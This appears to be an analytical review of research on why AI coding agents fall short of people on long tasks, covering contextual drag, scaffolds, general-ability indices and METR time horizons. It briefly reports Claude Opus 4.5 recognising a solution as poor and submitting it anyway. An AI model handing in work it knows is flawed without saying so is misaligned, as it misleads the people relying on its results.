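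Reasoning does not fully protect a model from earlier errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect draft solutions to a problem, told them to check each draft, and then asked for a new solution. One wrong draft lowered average accuracy across four sets of competition maths problems from 86% to 83% for GPT-5, from 96% to 94% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 52% to 36% for Qwen3-32B, and from 51% to 18% for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B.

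The drafts affected the models' reasoning as well as their scores. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the solutions models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than the solutions they wrote from scratch were. Accuracy fell substantially on most of the tests even when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

The two experiments probably disagree because they give the model different kinds of earlier work. A model can ignore an old total and add up the numbers again, but a draft solution suggests a way of thinking about the problem. A software agent's record is more like the draft, since it contains a diagnosis and a plan the agent means to build on, and this should make a wrong diagnosis harder to abandon. But the losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were small, at most about six percentage points on any of the four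 maths sets. The experiment used single problems, not long agent runs, and both models are older than the best agents of December 2026.

Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs, looking for agents that kept repeating a mistake until the run failed. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on questions for a general assistant, 33% in online shopping and 48% in a simulated household. None of these tasks is software engineering, and repetition does not prove self-conditioning, because an agent that does not understand the problem will also repeat itself.

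Models may also treat their own mistakes differently from mistakes in text from other sources. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same false claim either in a model's own reasoning or in text labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. On school-style maths problems, models rarely objected to the claim in their own reasoning but often rejected it under another label. The wording was identical, so the models evidently could recognise the error. However, changing the label did little to improve their final accuracy, and they often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so a model that does not object to an error has not necessarily been misled by it.

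### How much of the decline is due to slips?

GPT-5's results allow a rough estimate of how much random slips contribute. METR's curve falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to about 50% on tasks of around two hours, a drop of about 50 percentage points. The tasks GPT-5 never solved account for about 33 of those points. If it failed half of its runs on the tasks with mixed results, those tasks account for the other 17, and random slips would explain about a third of the drop.

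Self-conditioning would mostly belong to the same third, because it starts with a slip and should cause only some runs to fail. The exception is an agent that makes the same first mistake every time, which is a more stable weakness than a slip.

The estimate could be too low, since an agent that fails a task six times may still be able to solve it. Some tasks may contain so many risky steps that slips nearly always end the run. The estimate could also be too high, because an agent may succeed on some runs and fail on others depending on whether it happens to choose a strategy that works, and a poor choice of strategy is more than a slip. A similar calculation for newer agents would need longer tasks, for which METR has far fewer results.

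Without random slips, GPT-5 would have always solved the third of these tasks on which its results were mixed, raising its success rate from about a half to about two thirds. To solve the remaining third, it would still have needed a better understanding of the problem or a better way of working.

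## Can better tools and scaffolding close the gap when the model stays the same?

Better tools and scaffolding mostly can't close the gap for the strongest models. In 2024 a better scaffold raised one leading model's success rate at fixing software bugs by more than half. By 2026 the best models fixed about as many bugs with a bare command line as with Claude Code. Weaker models and agents short of memory still gained a lot from extra support.

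### What a fixed-model test can show

The test keeps the model's weights the same and changes only the scaffold. The model cannot have become better at understanding code, so if the agent completes more tasks, the gain should come from support for acting. Large gains would suggest that the model already had the ability and used it badly. If no scaffold helps, general ability becomes the more likely limit.

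Both inferences have exceptions. A scaffold can do part of the reasoning as well as help the model act. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a benchmark of multi-day travel plans with many constraints, on which GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Adding formal verifiers and critics raised the best result to about 65%, but these tools supplied part of the answer by finding which constraints a plan broke.

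A lack of gains from a better scaffold is also ambiguous, because the model may still lack agentic skills that are learned in training and that a scaffold cannot add. A to-do list can remind an agent to check its work, but the model still has to decide what to check. Training can even tie a model to one scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research in which models trained further on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 percentage points when moved to another.

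### SWE-agent and GPT-4 Turbo

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need software designed for them, much as programmers prefer a code editor to a bare command line. They kept GPT-4 Turbo as the model and gave it a few special commands. The search command listed results only if there were 50 or fewer, and otherwise returned a message requesting a narrower query. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. The edit command replaced a range of lines and rejected any change that introduced a serious syntax error.

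On the 300 bugs of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller relative of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent when it was shown a worked example. Without the example, it fixed 7.3% and 16.3%, so SWE-agent's interface added seven to nine percentage points. Claude 3 Opus, another leading model of the time, fixed 13% with SWE-agent. Changing the interface therefore made at least as much difference as switching between the two models.

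Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time. Without the edit command, the success rate fell from 18% to 10.3%, and without the syntax check it fell to 15%. Showing whole files lowered it to 12.7%, and keeping the full text of every earlier result lowered it to 15%. Removing the search commands lowered it only to 15.7%, but replacing them with a search that showed one result at a time lowered it to 12%, because the agent stepped through every result and used up its budget. A three-point drop is only nine bugs, so luck may account for some of the smaller effects.

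These tools mainly stopped small errors from spreading. After one failed edit, the agent's chance of eventually making a valid one fell from 90.5% to 57.2%. But when an AI model sorted the 248 unsolved bugs, it attributed 52% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow and 23% to a run of failed edits.

The special interface has since lost its advantage. Some of the same developers now maintain mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and never shortens the history. Liu and Han ran four recent models on about 445 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. On average, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Models have probably learned in training to do what SWE-agent's commands once did for them.

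### Seven frameworks with one model

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, November 2025) compared seven open-source frameworks, all using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The agents wrote small programs from descriptions, looked for security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and tried to fix the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The table covers the bug-fixing task.

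| Framework | Bugs fixed | Cost of the 300 attempts | Share of steps spent on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, third round | 54% | $107 for all three rounds | 14% |
| SWE-agent | 53% | $42 | 15% |
| Trae | 51% | $16 | 25% |
| OpenHands | 49% | $54 | 36% |
| OWL | 10% | $2 | 2% |
| GPTswarm | 5% | $2 | 17% |
| AgentOrchestra | 3% | $64 | 45% |

With the same model, scores differ by as much as 51 points across scaffolds, but the top four are within five points of each other. The bottom three had no tool for producing a patch in the required format, so even a correct fix could count as a failure. The gap between the two groups therefore shows the effect of lacking an essential tool, and is little evidence of how much a good scaffold improves on an adequate one.

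The frameworks also failed in different ways. OWL hardly ever corrected itself, and GPTswarm allowed only three rounds of action. AgentOrchestra, which divides the work among several agents, spent almost half its steps on corrections but fixed only ten bugs. Yin and colleagues think its planning agent received too much information from the others. Total costs across all three kinds of work ranged from $16 for GPTswarm to $370 for AgentOrchestra, which came last at both fixing bugs and finding security flaws.

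Changing the scaffold can change how agents fail without much changing how often they fail. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks, and each model's success rate varied by at most eight percentage points across scaffolds. With both models, agents in Goose tended to stop when stuck, agents in OpenHands submitted wrong answers or ran out of turns, and agents in OpenCode more often ran out of time. A failure that researchers label "premature abandonment" may therefore be partly due to the scaffold.

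### Claude Code and Codex in METR's tests

AI companies put far more work into their coding products than evaluators put into test scaffolds, so those products might lengthen the time horizon. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested this with two models.

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes one action at a time, and GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each step in Triframe, another copy of the model gives advice. The model then proposes several actions and rates them, as o1 did in the scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Both products give the model long instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

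METR compared the horizons by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results and recalculating both. A clearly better scaffold would have the longer horizon in nearly every sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token allowance from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

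Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that these products are mostly used with a person at the keyboard. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. In another run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The to-do list helped it plan but didn't help it judge when to abandon the plan. If agents lack that judgment, the limit is still agentic skill, but a kind that has to come from training.

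*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used 58 chains of requests to test whether fuller scaffolds help more when an agent has to build on its own earlier work. It compared four models in three fuller scaffolds with the same models in mini-SWE-agent. None of the 12 pairings of model and fuller scaffold clearly beat mini-SWE-agent, and five were clearly worse.

### Memory, plans and tools, one at a time

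Comparisons of whole products can miss the benefit of one part if another part does harm. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built their own scaffold so they could remove parts separately. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

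| Model | Full scaffold | No planning aid | Command line only | No shortening of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 24.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% | 67.4% |

The planning aid was a written plan that the model updated and saw again at every turn. Without it, the smallest model ended 69% of its runs before editing any file. The plan nearly doubled that model's success rate, as one would expect if the model had some of the ability it needed but gave up too soon. The two strongest models did slightly worse with the plan, but their runs cost about 30% less, largely because they did less checking after an edit.

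Shortening the history raised success by an average of 36 points with a context window of 32,000 tokens, compared with 2.7 points at 128,000. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from overflowing the window and stopping. The agents ran longer but otherwise behaved much the same. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar effect in a window of about 20,000 tokens, where trimming old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

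The effect of changing a model's tools depends heavily on its training. Without its usual tools, the smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that were not there, which ended 66% of its runs on a set of command-line tasks. The largest Nemotron did better with only a command line than with the full set of tools. The Mistral model was about as strong as the largest Nemotron, but it lost 23 points on SWE-bench when it had only the command line, so a model that scores well may still need the right interface.

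The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds on a looser measure of success (correlation −0.73), but not in how often they earned full credit (0.16).

### A better scaffold or the next model?

Liu and Han's results allow a comparison of the two kinds of improvement on the same benchmark. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged where they ran an agent twice. The row for Claude Opus 5.5 covers 391 of the roughly 445 bugs.

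| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Gain from the better of the two fuller scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | +2.0 |

Qwen3.6 running in mini-SWE-agent fixes 70.9% of the bugs. Switching to the better of the fuller scaffolds lowers that by 1.2 points, while keeping mini-SWE-agent and switching to Qwen3.8 raises it by 8.4. Across all four models, the better of the fuller scaffolds adds an average of 0.4 points. Moving from one model to the next down the mini-SWE-agent column adds between 2.5 and 11.3 points, or 7.4 on average, though only the first move is between models from the same company.

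A minor model update can improve results no more than a change of scaffold does. Liu and Han also tested agents on 45 harder bugs, which annotators had estimated would take an hour or more to fix. When DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, the average number solved rose from 19 to 27 in OpenCode and from 22 to 23.5 in Claude Code, but fell from 22 to 20.5 in mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 solved one more bug than Opus 5. These differences are hard to interpret because running the same agent again typically changed the outcome on 13% of the bugs.

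Changing the scaffold also changed the outcome on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. Liu and Han then tested whether each scaffold reliably fixed certain bugs that the other did not. For the two Qwen models, they looked at bugs that only one of two scaffolds fixed in each of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five of these bugs, and a different one succeeded each time on seven. When they compared the two models in the same scaffold, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 bugs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that changing the scaffold has much the same effect as trying again, while changing the model lets the agent reliably solve some tasks it otherwise couldn't. If so, a new scaffold does little for tasks that an agent fails every time.

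Larger collections also suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold, as did the comparison of 19 agents by Mehtiyev and Assunção. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and estimated that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. Their models ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which widens the gap between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing three strong open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and scaffold 0.3%.

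Some pairings of model and scaffold are exceptions. Qwen3.8 scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. This happened in 34 runs, 33 of which failed. A small change to OpenCode might recover some of those losses.

### Has anyone found the best scaffold?

A disappointing result applies only to the scaffolds tried so far. If Yang and colleagues had not built SWE-agent, 11% might have looked like the limit of what GPT-4 Turbo could do on those bugs. *Position* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which covers a set of command-line tasks, vary by 20 points or more between scaffolds. Liu and Han found much smaller differences in controlled comparisons, and some of the leaderboard variation may come from faulty or unequal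 set-ups. They cite one scaffold that scored 19% or 73% on the same benchmark, depending on how fully the researchers had connected it to the test.

In April 2026 the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argued that METR had been underestimating agents since May 2025 because it did not test them in Claude Code or Codex. A reader pointed out that METR had run such tests, and the authors corrected the post, though one of them found the result "really surprising".

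METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model and to find spurious failures, which are caused by the set-up and not by the agent. It fixes these failures, then measures the model on a separate, larger set of tasks so that it does not tailor the scaffold to the test tasks.

METR's researcher also read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code and Codex did much worse than the default scaffolds. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored them. The researcher had also changed the software to retry requests that timed out and show the agent how many tokens it had left. Looking for faults only where the products did badly favours them, but they still did not outperform the default scaffolds.

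The set-up around a model can still affect its score. When METR moved to different testing software in January 2026, o3 and the older GPT-4o did significantly worse on the original tasks, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. But on the enlarged task set, o3's horizon was almost the same with either software, at 116 and 119 minutes.

METR's researcher thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve the products' results. GPT-5-Codex, a related OpenAI model, might also work better in Codex than GPT-5 does, although the researcher doubted it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would matter, since it would raise the horizon from about three and a half hours, METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time, to about seven.

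More engineering on current scaffold designs does not look promising for bug fixing. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and the number of the 45 harder bugs it fixed was within one of its total in the current version. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of another scaffold, which found that with a fixed model, performance did not improve significantly and token use nearly doubled. An undiscovered design could matter more on projects that last for weeks, where an agent has to divide up the work and keep track of it for much longer than any of these bugs require.

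## Is skill as an agent separate from general ability?

Comparisons between models suggest that skill as an agent and general ability mostly go together. Models that do well on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks usually have long time horizons too, and the clearest exceptions differ from the expected horizon by less than a factor of two. Claude models are somewhat better agents than their general scores predict. But such comparisons can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, and poor skill as an agent may be one.

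If agency is a separate skill, two models with equal general ability could differ a lot on long agentic tasks. Training a model mainly to act as an agent could also raise its scores on those tasks without raising its scores in, say, mathematics. Testing either prediction requires a measure of general ability, and researchers have borrowed one from intelligence testing.

### How a general factor is found

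In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying ability to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

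A small invented example has four models and two tests.

| Model | Maths score | Agentic score | Average of the two, compared with the group | Agentic score minus maths score, compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −15 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 0 | +10 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| D | 50 | 40 | +15 | 0 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.8. When two tests have equally spread scores, the general component is their average, which accounts for (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%, of the variation. The difference between the tests accounts for the other 10%.

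B and C have the same general score, but B scores ten points higher than C on agentic tasks and ten points lower on maths. So a general component can account for 90% of the variation even when agentic skill is partly separate.

The high correlation also depends on including A and D. Suppose A is an old model and D a new one. Even if developers improved maths and agentic skill through separate work, D would still be better at both.

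### Epoch AI's index and the Claude component

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes from the start that one number describes each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's abilities, but it predicted most benchmarks fairly well. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

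In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further components in the same data. The general component captured about half of the variation between models. Every benchmark, from science questions to software repair, had a positive weight on it, and most of the weights were similar.

Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and only slightly. Models scored high on it if they were good at office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and low if they were better at understanding video and images or at very hard maths. The post's author first interpreted it as "good at agentic tasks", but a colleague pointed out that it distinguished Claude models from others. The five models with the highest scores were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

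One would expect this pattern if developers can train agentic skill separately, because Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding. But the component is weak, and many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from similar cases.

Later results support part of this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compared Claude models' general scores with their scores on separate indices for software engineering and maths. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, were better at software engineering than their general scores predicted. The shortfall in maths may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. In November Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified margins of error.

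Other studies have found an even larger general factor. It explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 79% among recent models in *One Capability or Many* (2026). Krakauer's figure was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical tests of people.

Differences in release date inflate these figures. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Krakauer compared only models from the same period and found that the general component's share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. None of the four benchmarks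 was agentic.

Agentic skill may itself be several skills. *Messier* (2026) estimated the abilities of 55 models in five kinds of work: programming, research and reasoning, business workflows, operating graphical interfaces, and calling functions. One component explained 55% of the variation, and three were needed to explain 80%. So a model that is unusually good at operating a desktop may not be unusually good at repairing software. Similarly, SWE-bench Verified was not among the benchmarks that contributed most to the Claude component in Epoch AI's analysis.

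### Does general ability predict the time horizon?

Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had tested to find a formula linking capability to the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. In minutes, the formula is

50% horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The two measures were closely related, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard multiple-choice science questions, gave an R² of 0.75 on their own. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which is an agentic test, predicted worse than guessing the average. But developers often ran SWE-bench with different scaffolds, and only a few of the models had scores on both it and METR's tasks, so these results do not show that science questions measure agency better than software repair does.

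Under the formula, the horizon doubles each time capability rises by 0.19, or about 4.5 points on the index's published scale. Epoch AI's figure was roughly five points when the index launched in 2025, and Naam used the same figure for 80% horizons.

If some models are better agents than their general ability suggests, their horizons should be longer than the formula predicts. The first three predictions in the table come from applying the formula to the capabilities Ho and colleagues published. Epoch AI made the fourth with a later version of the index, according to AIgazine.

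| Model | Horizon predicted from general ability | METR's estimate | Estimate divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 min | about 50 min | 1.4 |
| o3 | 1 h 48 min | 1 h 34 min | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 1 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 h 36 min | 4 h 49 min | 1.9 |

The two Claude models beat their predictions and the two OpenAI models fell short, as the Claude component would suggest. But four models is a very small sample, and the horizons are uncertain: the interval for Opus 4.5 began at 1 hour 50 minutes, so it included the predicted value.

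The differences are also small compared with the effect of general ability. According to the same formula, the rise in capability from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 lengthened the horizon about 48-fold. The largest gap in the table is less than twofold, equivalent to four or five points on the index. Even if general ability and agentic skill are separate, most of the growth in horizons came while both were rising.

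The relationship has held up for newer models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's version of the index, which adds the company's own benchmarks, and fitted METR's 50% horizons with an R² above 0.99. It also predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR had published one, and METR's estimate was four hours. The prediction of 40.3 hours at 50% is harder to check, because METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours with its tasks.

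#### Predicting agents from short questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict agentic scores without running an agent. They started with about 60,000 short questions from 19 benchmarks. For each of four agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, they picked a small set of questions whose results best tracked scores on that benchmark. They then predicted each of 14 models' scores using a formula fitted to the other 13.

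With as few as 100 questions, the method's predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average. It also correctly predicted which model would score higher in about 85% of pairs, which means it got about 14 of the 91 pairs among the 14 models wrong.

These results suggest that most differences in agentic performance show up in short tests. They don't show that a single general ability explains the differences, because the 19 benchmarks cover planning, calling tools and debugging as well as knowledge and maths. Training a model heavily as an agent might improve its answers to those questions too. With so many questions and so few models, results on some questions may have matched the agentic scores by chance, though testing on a model left out of the fitting guards against this.

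*APTBench* (2025), by contrast, suggests that agentic skill is separate. It compared the general scores of base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, with the agentic scores of the finished models. The correlations appeared limited, as we would expect if the later training added a separate skill. But the base models' general scores were close together, which weakens correlations even when the two abilities are the same.

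### Can training improve agentic skill alone?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component captures so much of the variation. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Claude's profile is the closest thing in these data to an experiment on training.

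Anthropic's focus on agentic coding produced models that were unusually good at it but not exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which getting better at one skill doesn't necessarily improve the others. The heavy spending on specialised training tasks also suggests this, since it would be less necessary if every improvement carried over.

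Claude's maths gap has narrowed recently, which fits either account. Anthropic may have put more work into maths, or its training for agents may have made the models better at reasoning in general. To tell these apart, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on long agentic tasks and another copy on hard one-step problems, then test both on both kinds of work. Comparing finished products can't replace this experiment, because companies change the data, model size and training method all at once.

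In a contingent world, "general ability" would still be a useful summary of a model's scores, but it wouldn't cause them. Krakauer draws the same distinction for human intelligence, between a statistical pattern and a mental capacity that produces it. Even a very accurate forecast of the time horizon from the index therefore wouldn't prove that a lack of general ability holds agents back.

### Could every model share the same weakness?

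Suppose every model gives up too early on long tasks, and to the same extent. Giving up early would not explain any of the differences between models, so principal component analysis would not find it, and the index would still predict horizons well. Weak agentic skill could then still be keeping all of them behind people.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't show whether agentic skill is separate from general ability, because it measures difficulty by how other AI models do, not by how people do. Comparing its software and general versions over time doesn't help either. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts every version on the same overall scale, so the comparison can't show whether one skill is improving faster than the rest.

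Different kinds of tasks can be compared by how long they take a person. If models lack agency, their time horizons should be much shorter on tasks that require a lot of independent action than on tasks that require little. WeirdML, a set of 17 unusual machine learning problems, could provide tasks of the second kind. In one problem, the model must write a program that recognises which of five shapes is hidden among scattered points. It submits a single Python script, which must finish within two minutes. Some WeirdML problems are hard to think through, but they give the model much less to explore or keep track of than METR's longer tasks.

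*WeirdML Time Horizons* does find longer horizons, estimating 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's corrected estimates of about 3 and 12 hours. The same models therefore seem to have horizons three to five times as long when the tasks require less agentic work.

But no one timed people on the WeirdML problems. The benchmark's creator had four language models estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need, and some of their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own estimates for three of the problems, written down beforehand, were three to eight times shorter than the models'. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates shortens the horizons by about the same factor, to 1.8–4.8 hours for GPT-5 and 4.7–12.6 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for each model falls within that model's range.

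The guesses about human times are therefore enough to explain the whole gap. The WeirdML estimates are also for a typical researcher without AI help, who would probably be slower than METR's contractors. A lack of agency could still account for part of the gap, especially since the adjustment rests on one person's estimates for three problems. The adjustment also made the results less consistent, because GPT-5's horizons at different required scores moved further apart.

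Even before the adjustment, GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the required score was higher. The creator suggests that a high score on one problem may take a clever idea and little code, while a moderate score on another may take a lot of routine code and no special insight. A person might need the same time for both, but an AI can write routine code far faster than a person can. Horizons can therefore differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to agency.

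The pace of progress doesn't suggest a separate agentic limit either. WeirdML horizons doubled about every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. METR's horizons doubled about every seven months over the longer run and every four months more recently. If developers had been quickly fixing a weakness specific to agents, METR's horizons should have grown clearly faster than WeirdML's. A better test would time the same group of people on two sets of tasks that need similar technical knowledge but different amounts of planning and exploration.

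### Are planning and recovery just reasoning?

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. That list mixes agentic skill with general ability, and greater reliability could come from either. They based this explanation on reading agents' runs and comparing their failures, which doesn't show how much each improvement contributed.

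One objection is that the list describes a single ability in several ways. Planning a software change requires working out what depends on what, and recovering from an error requires finding an explanation that fits the evidence, as a good scientist or mathematician does. Song and colleagues similarly argue that agentic tasks depend on abilities, such as planning and reasoning, that short benchmarks already measure. On this view, an agent that plans poorly is reasoning poorly, so the two are not separate explanations for its failure.

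The best reply is that having an ability is different from using it at the right time. Someone may know how to check a calculation and still hand it in unchecked. In METR's test of Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 submitted a solution it had already recognised as poor, so being better at answering one-step questions would not necessarily have changed what it did.

Someone who thinks there is only one ability could answer that knowing when to check is part of intelligence, and that a more capable model would do it without special training. This is plausible because general scores and horizons are strongly linked, with newer models improving on both. The distinction would still be useful if training on long tasks fixed failures that training on harder problems didn't, or the reverse, because a developer has to choose between them for its next training run.

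## Would learning on the job close the gap?

A failure to learn on the job probably didn't cause the gap that Greenblatt described in June 2025. A person given three hours on an unfamiliar project has almost no experience of it either. Better learning might still have closed the gap, because people who know a project work much faster than newcomers. Patel's explanation is much stronger for work that lasts for months, where an agent competes with people who know the project.

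### Patel's argument

In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and find small improvements as they practise a task, rather than because of their raw intelligence. He had seen models become quite useful partway through a session, but lose what they had learned when it ended. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him calling this a "huge huge problem" and reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed.

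Continuing to train a model after release is risky because the same weights hold old and new knowledge, so training on something new can overwrite what the model already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it differs from human forgetting, which is usually gradual.

Patel gave an example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a standard image problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the answer missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task will be different again. Nobody would build a separate training programme for each task, whereas a person can learn such tasks from a short explanation or a little practice.

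He also took the AI companies' spending as evidence. They pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, which he argued would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work. One reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says most jobs also need a lot of knowledge specific to the company. The spending is weak evidence, since a company might pay for training that helps it sell a product this year even if it expected a better method the following year.

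In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel added that current training works best on "grindable" tasks, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each have a copy of a software project and try to add the same feature. But they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon's website without Amazon blocking them, and nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a business. Patel argues that in those fields an AI has to learn from a small amount of real experience. If he is right, general programming skill is among the things agents least need to learn on the job, but such training can't teach them one company's private code and habits.

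### The newcomer argument

According to the newcomer argument against Patel's explanation, a skilled person given three hours does better than agents despite having no more experience of the project than they do. If so, project experience can't explain the person's lead.

The first premise is out of date, but the change supports the conclusion. Agents passed three hours on METR's tasks even though they started each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. In June 2026, Patel was still describing learning on the job as a missing ability, so developers had overcome whatever held agents back on those tasks without giving them that ability. However, METR designed the tasks to need little background knowledge, so they could hardly have shown a lack of it.

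Patel could object that METR's contractors, though new to the project, had years of relevant experience from earlier jobs. But that experience carries over between employers, so AI developers can try to supply it in training. An agent that lacks it needs better training before it starts, which is a different problem from being unable to improve on the job.

Even if both premises are true, the argument is only about the cause of the gap. An agent could have poor agentic skill and still beat a newcomer if it knew the project well enough. The argument also leaves out the newcomer's learning during the three hours, and that learning may be a large part of the work.

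### What is it worth to know a project?

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't have. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs, know where the relevant code is, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

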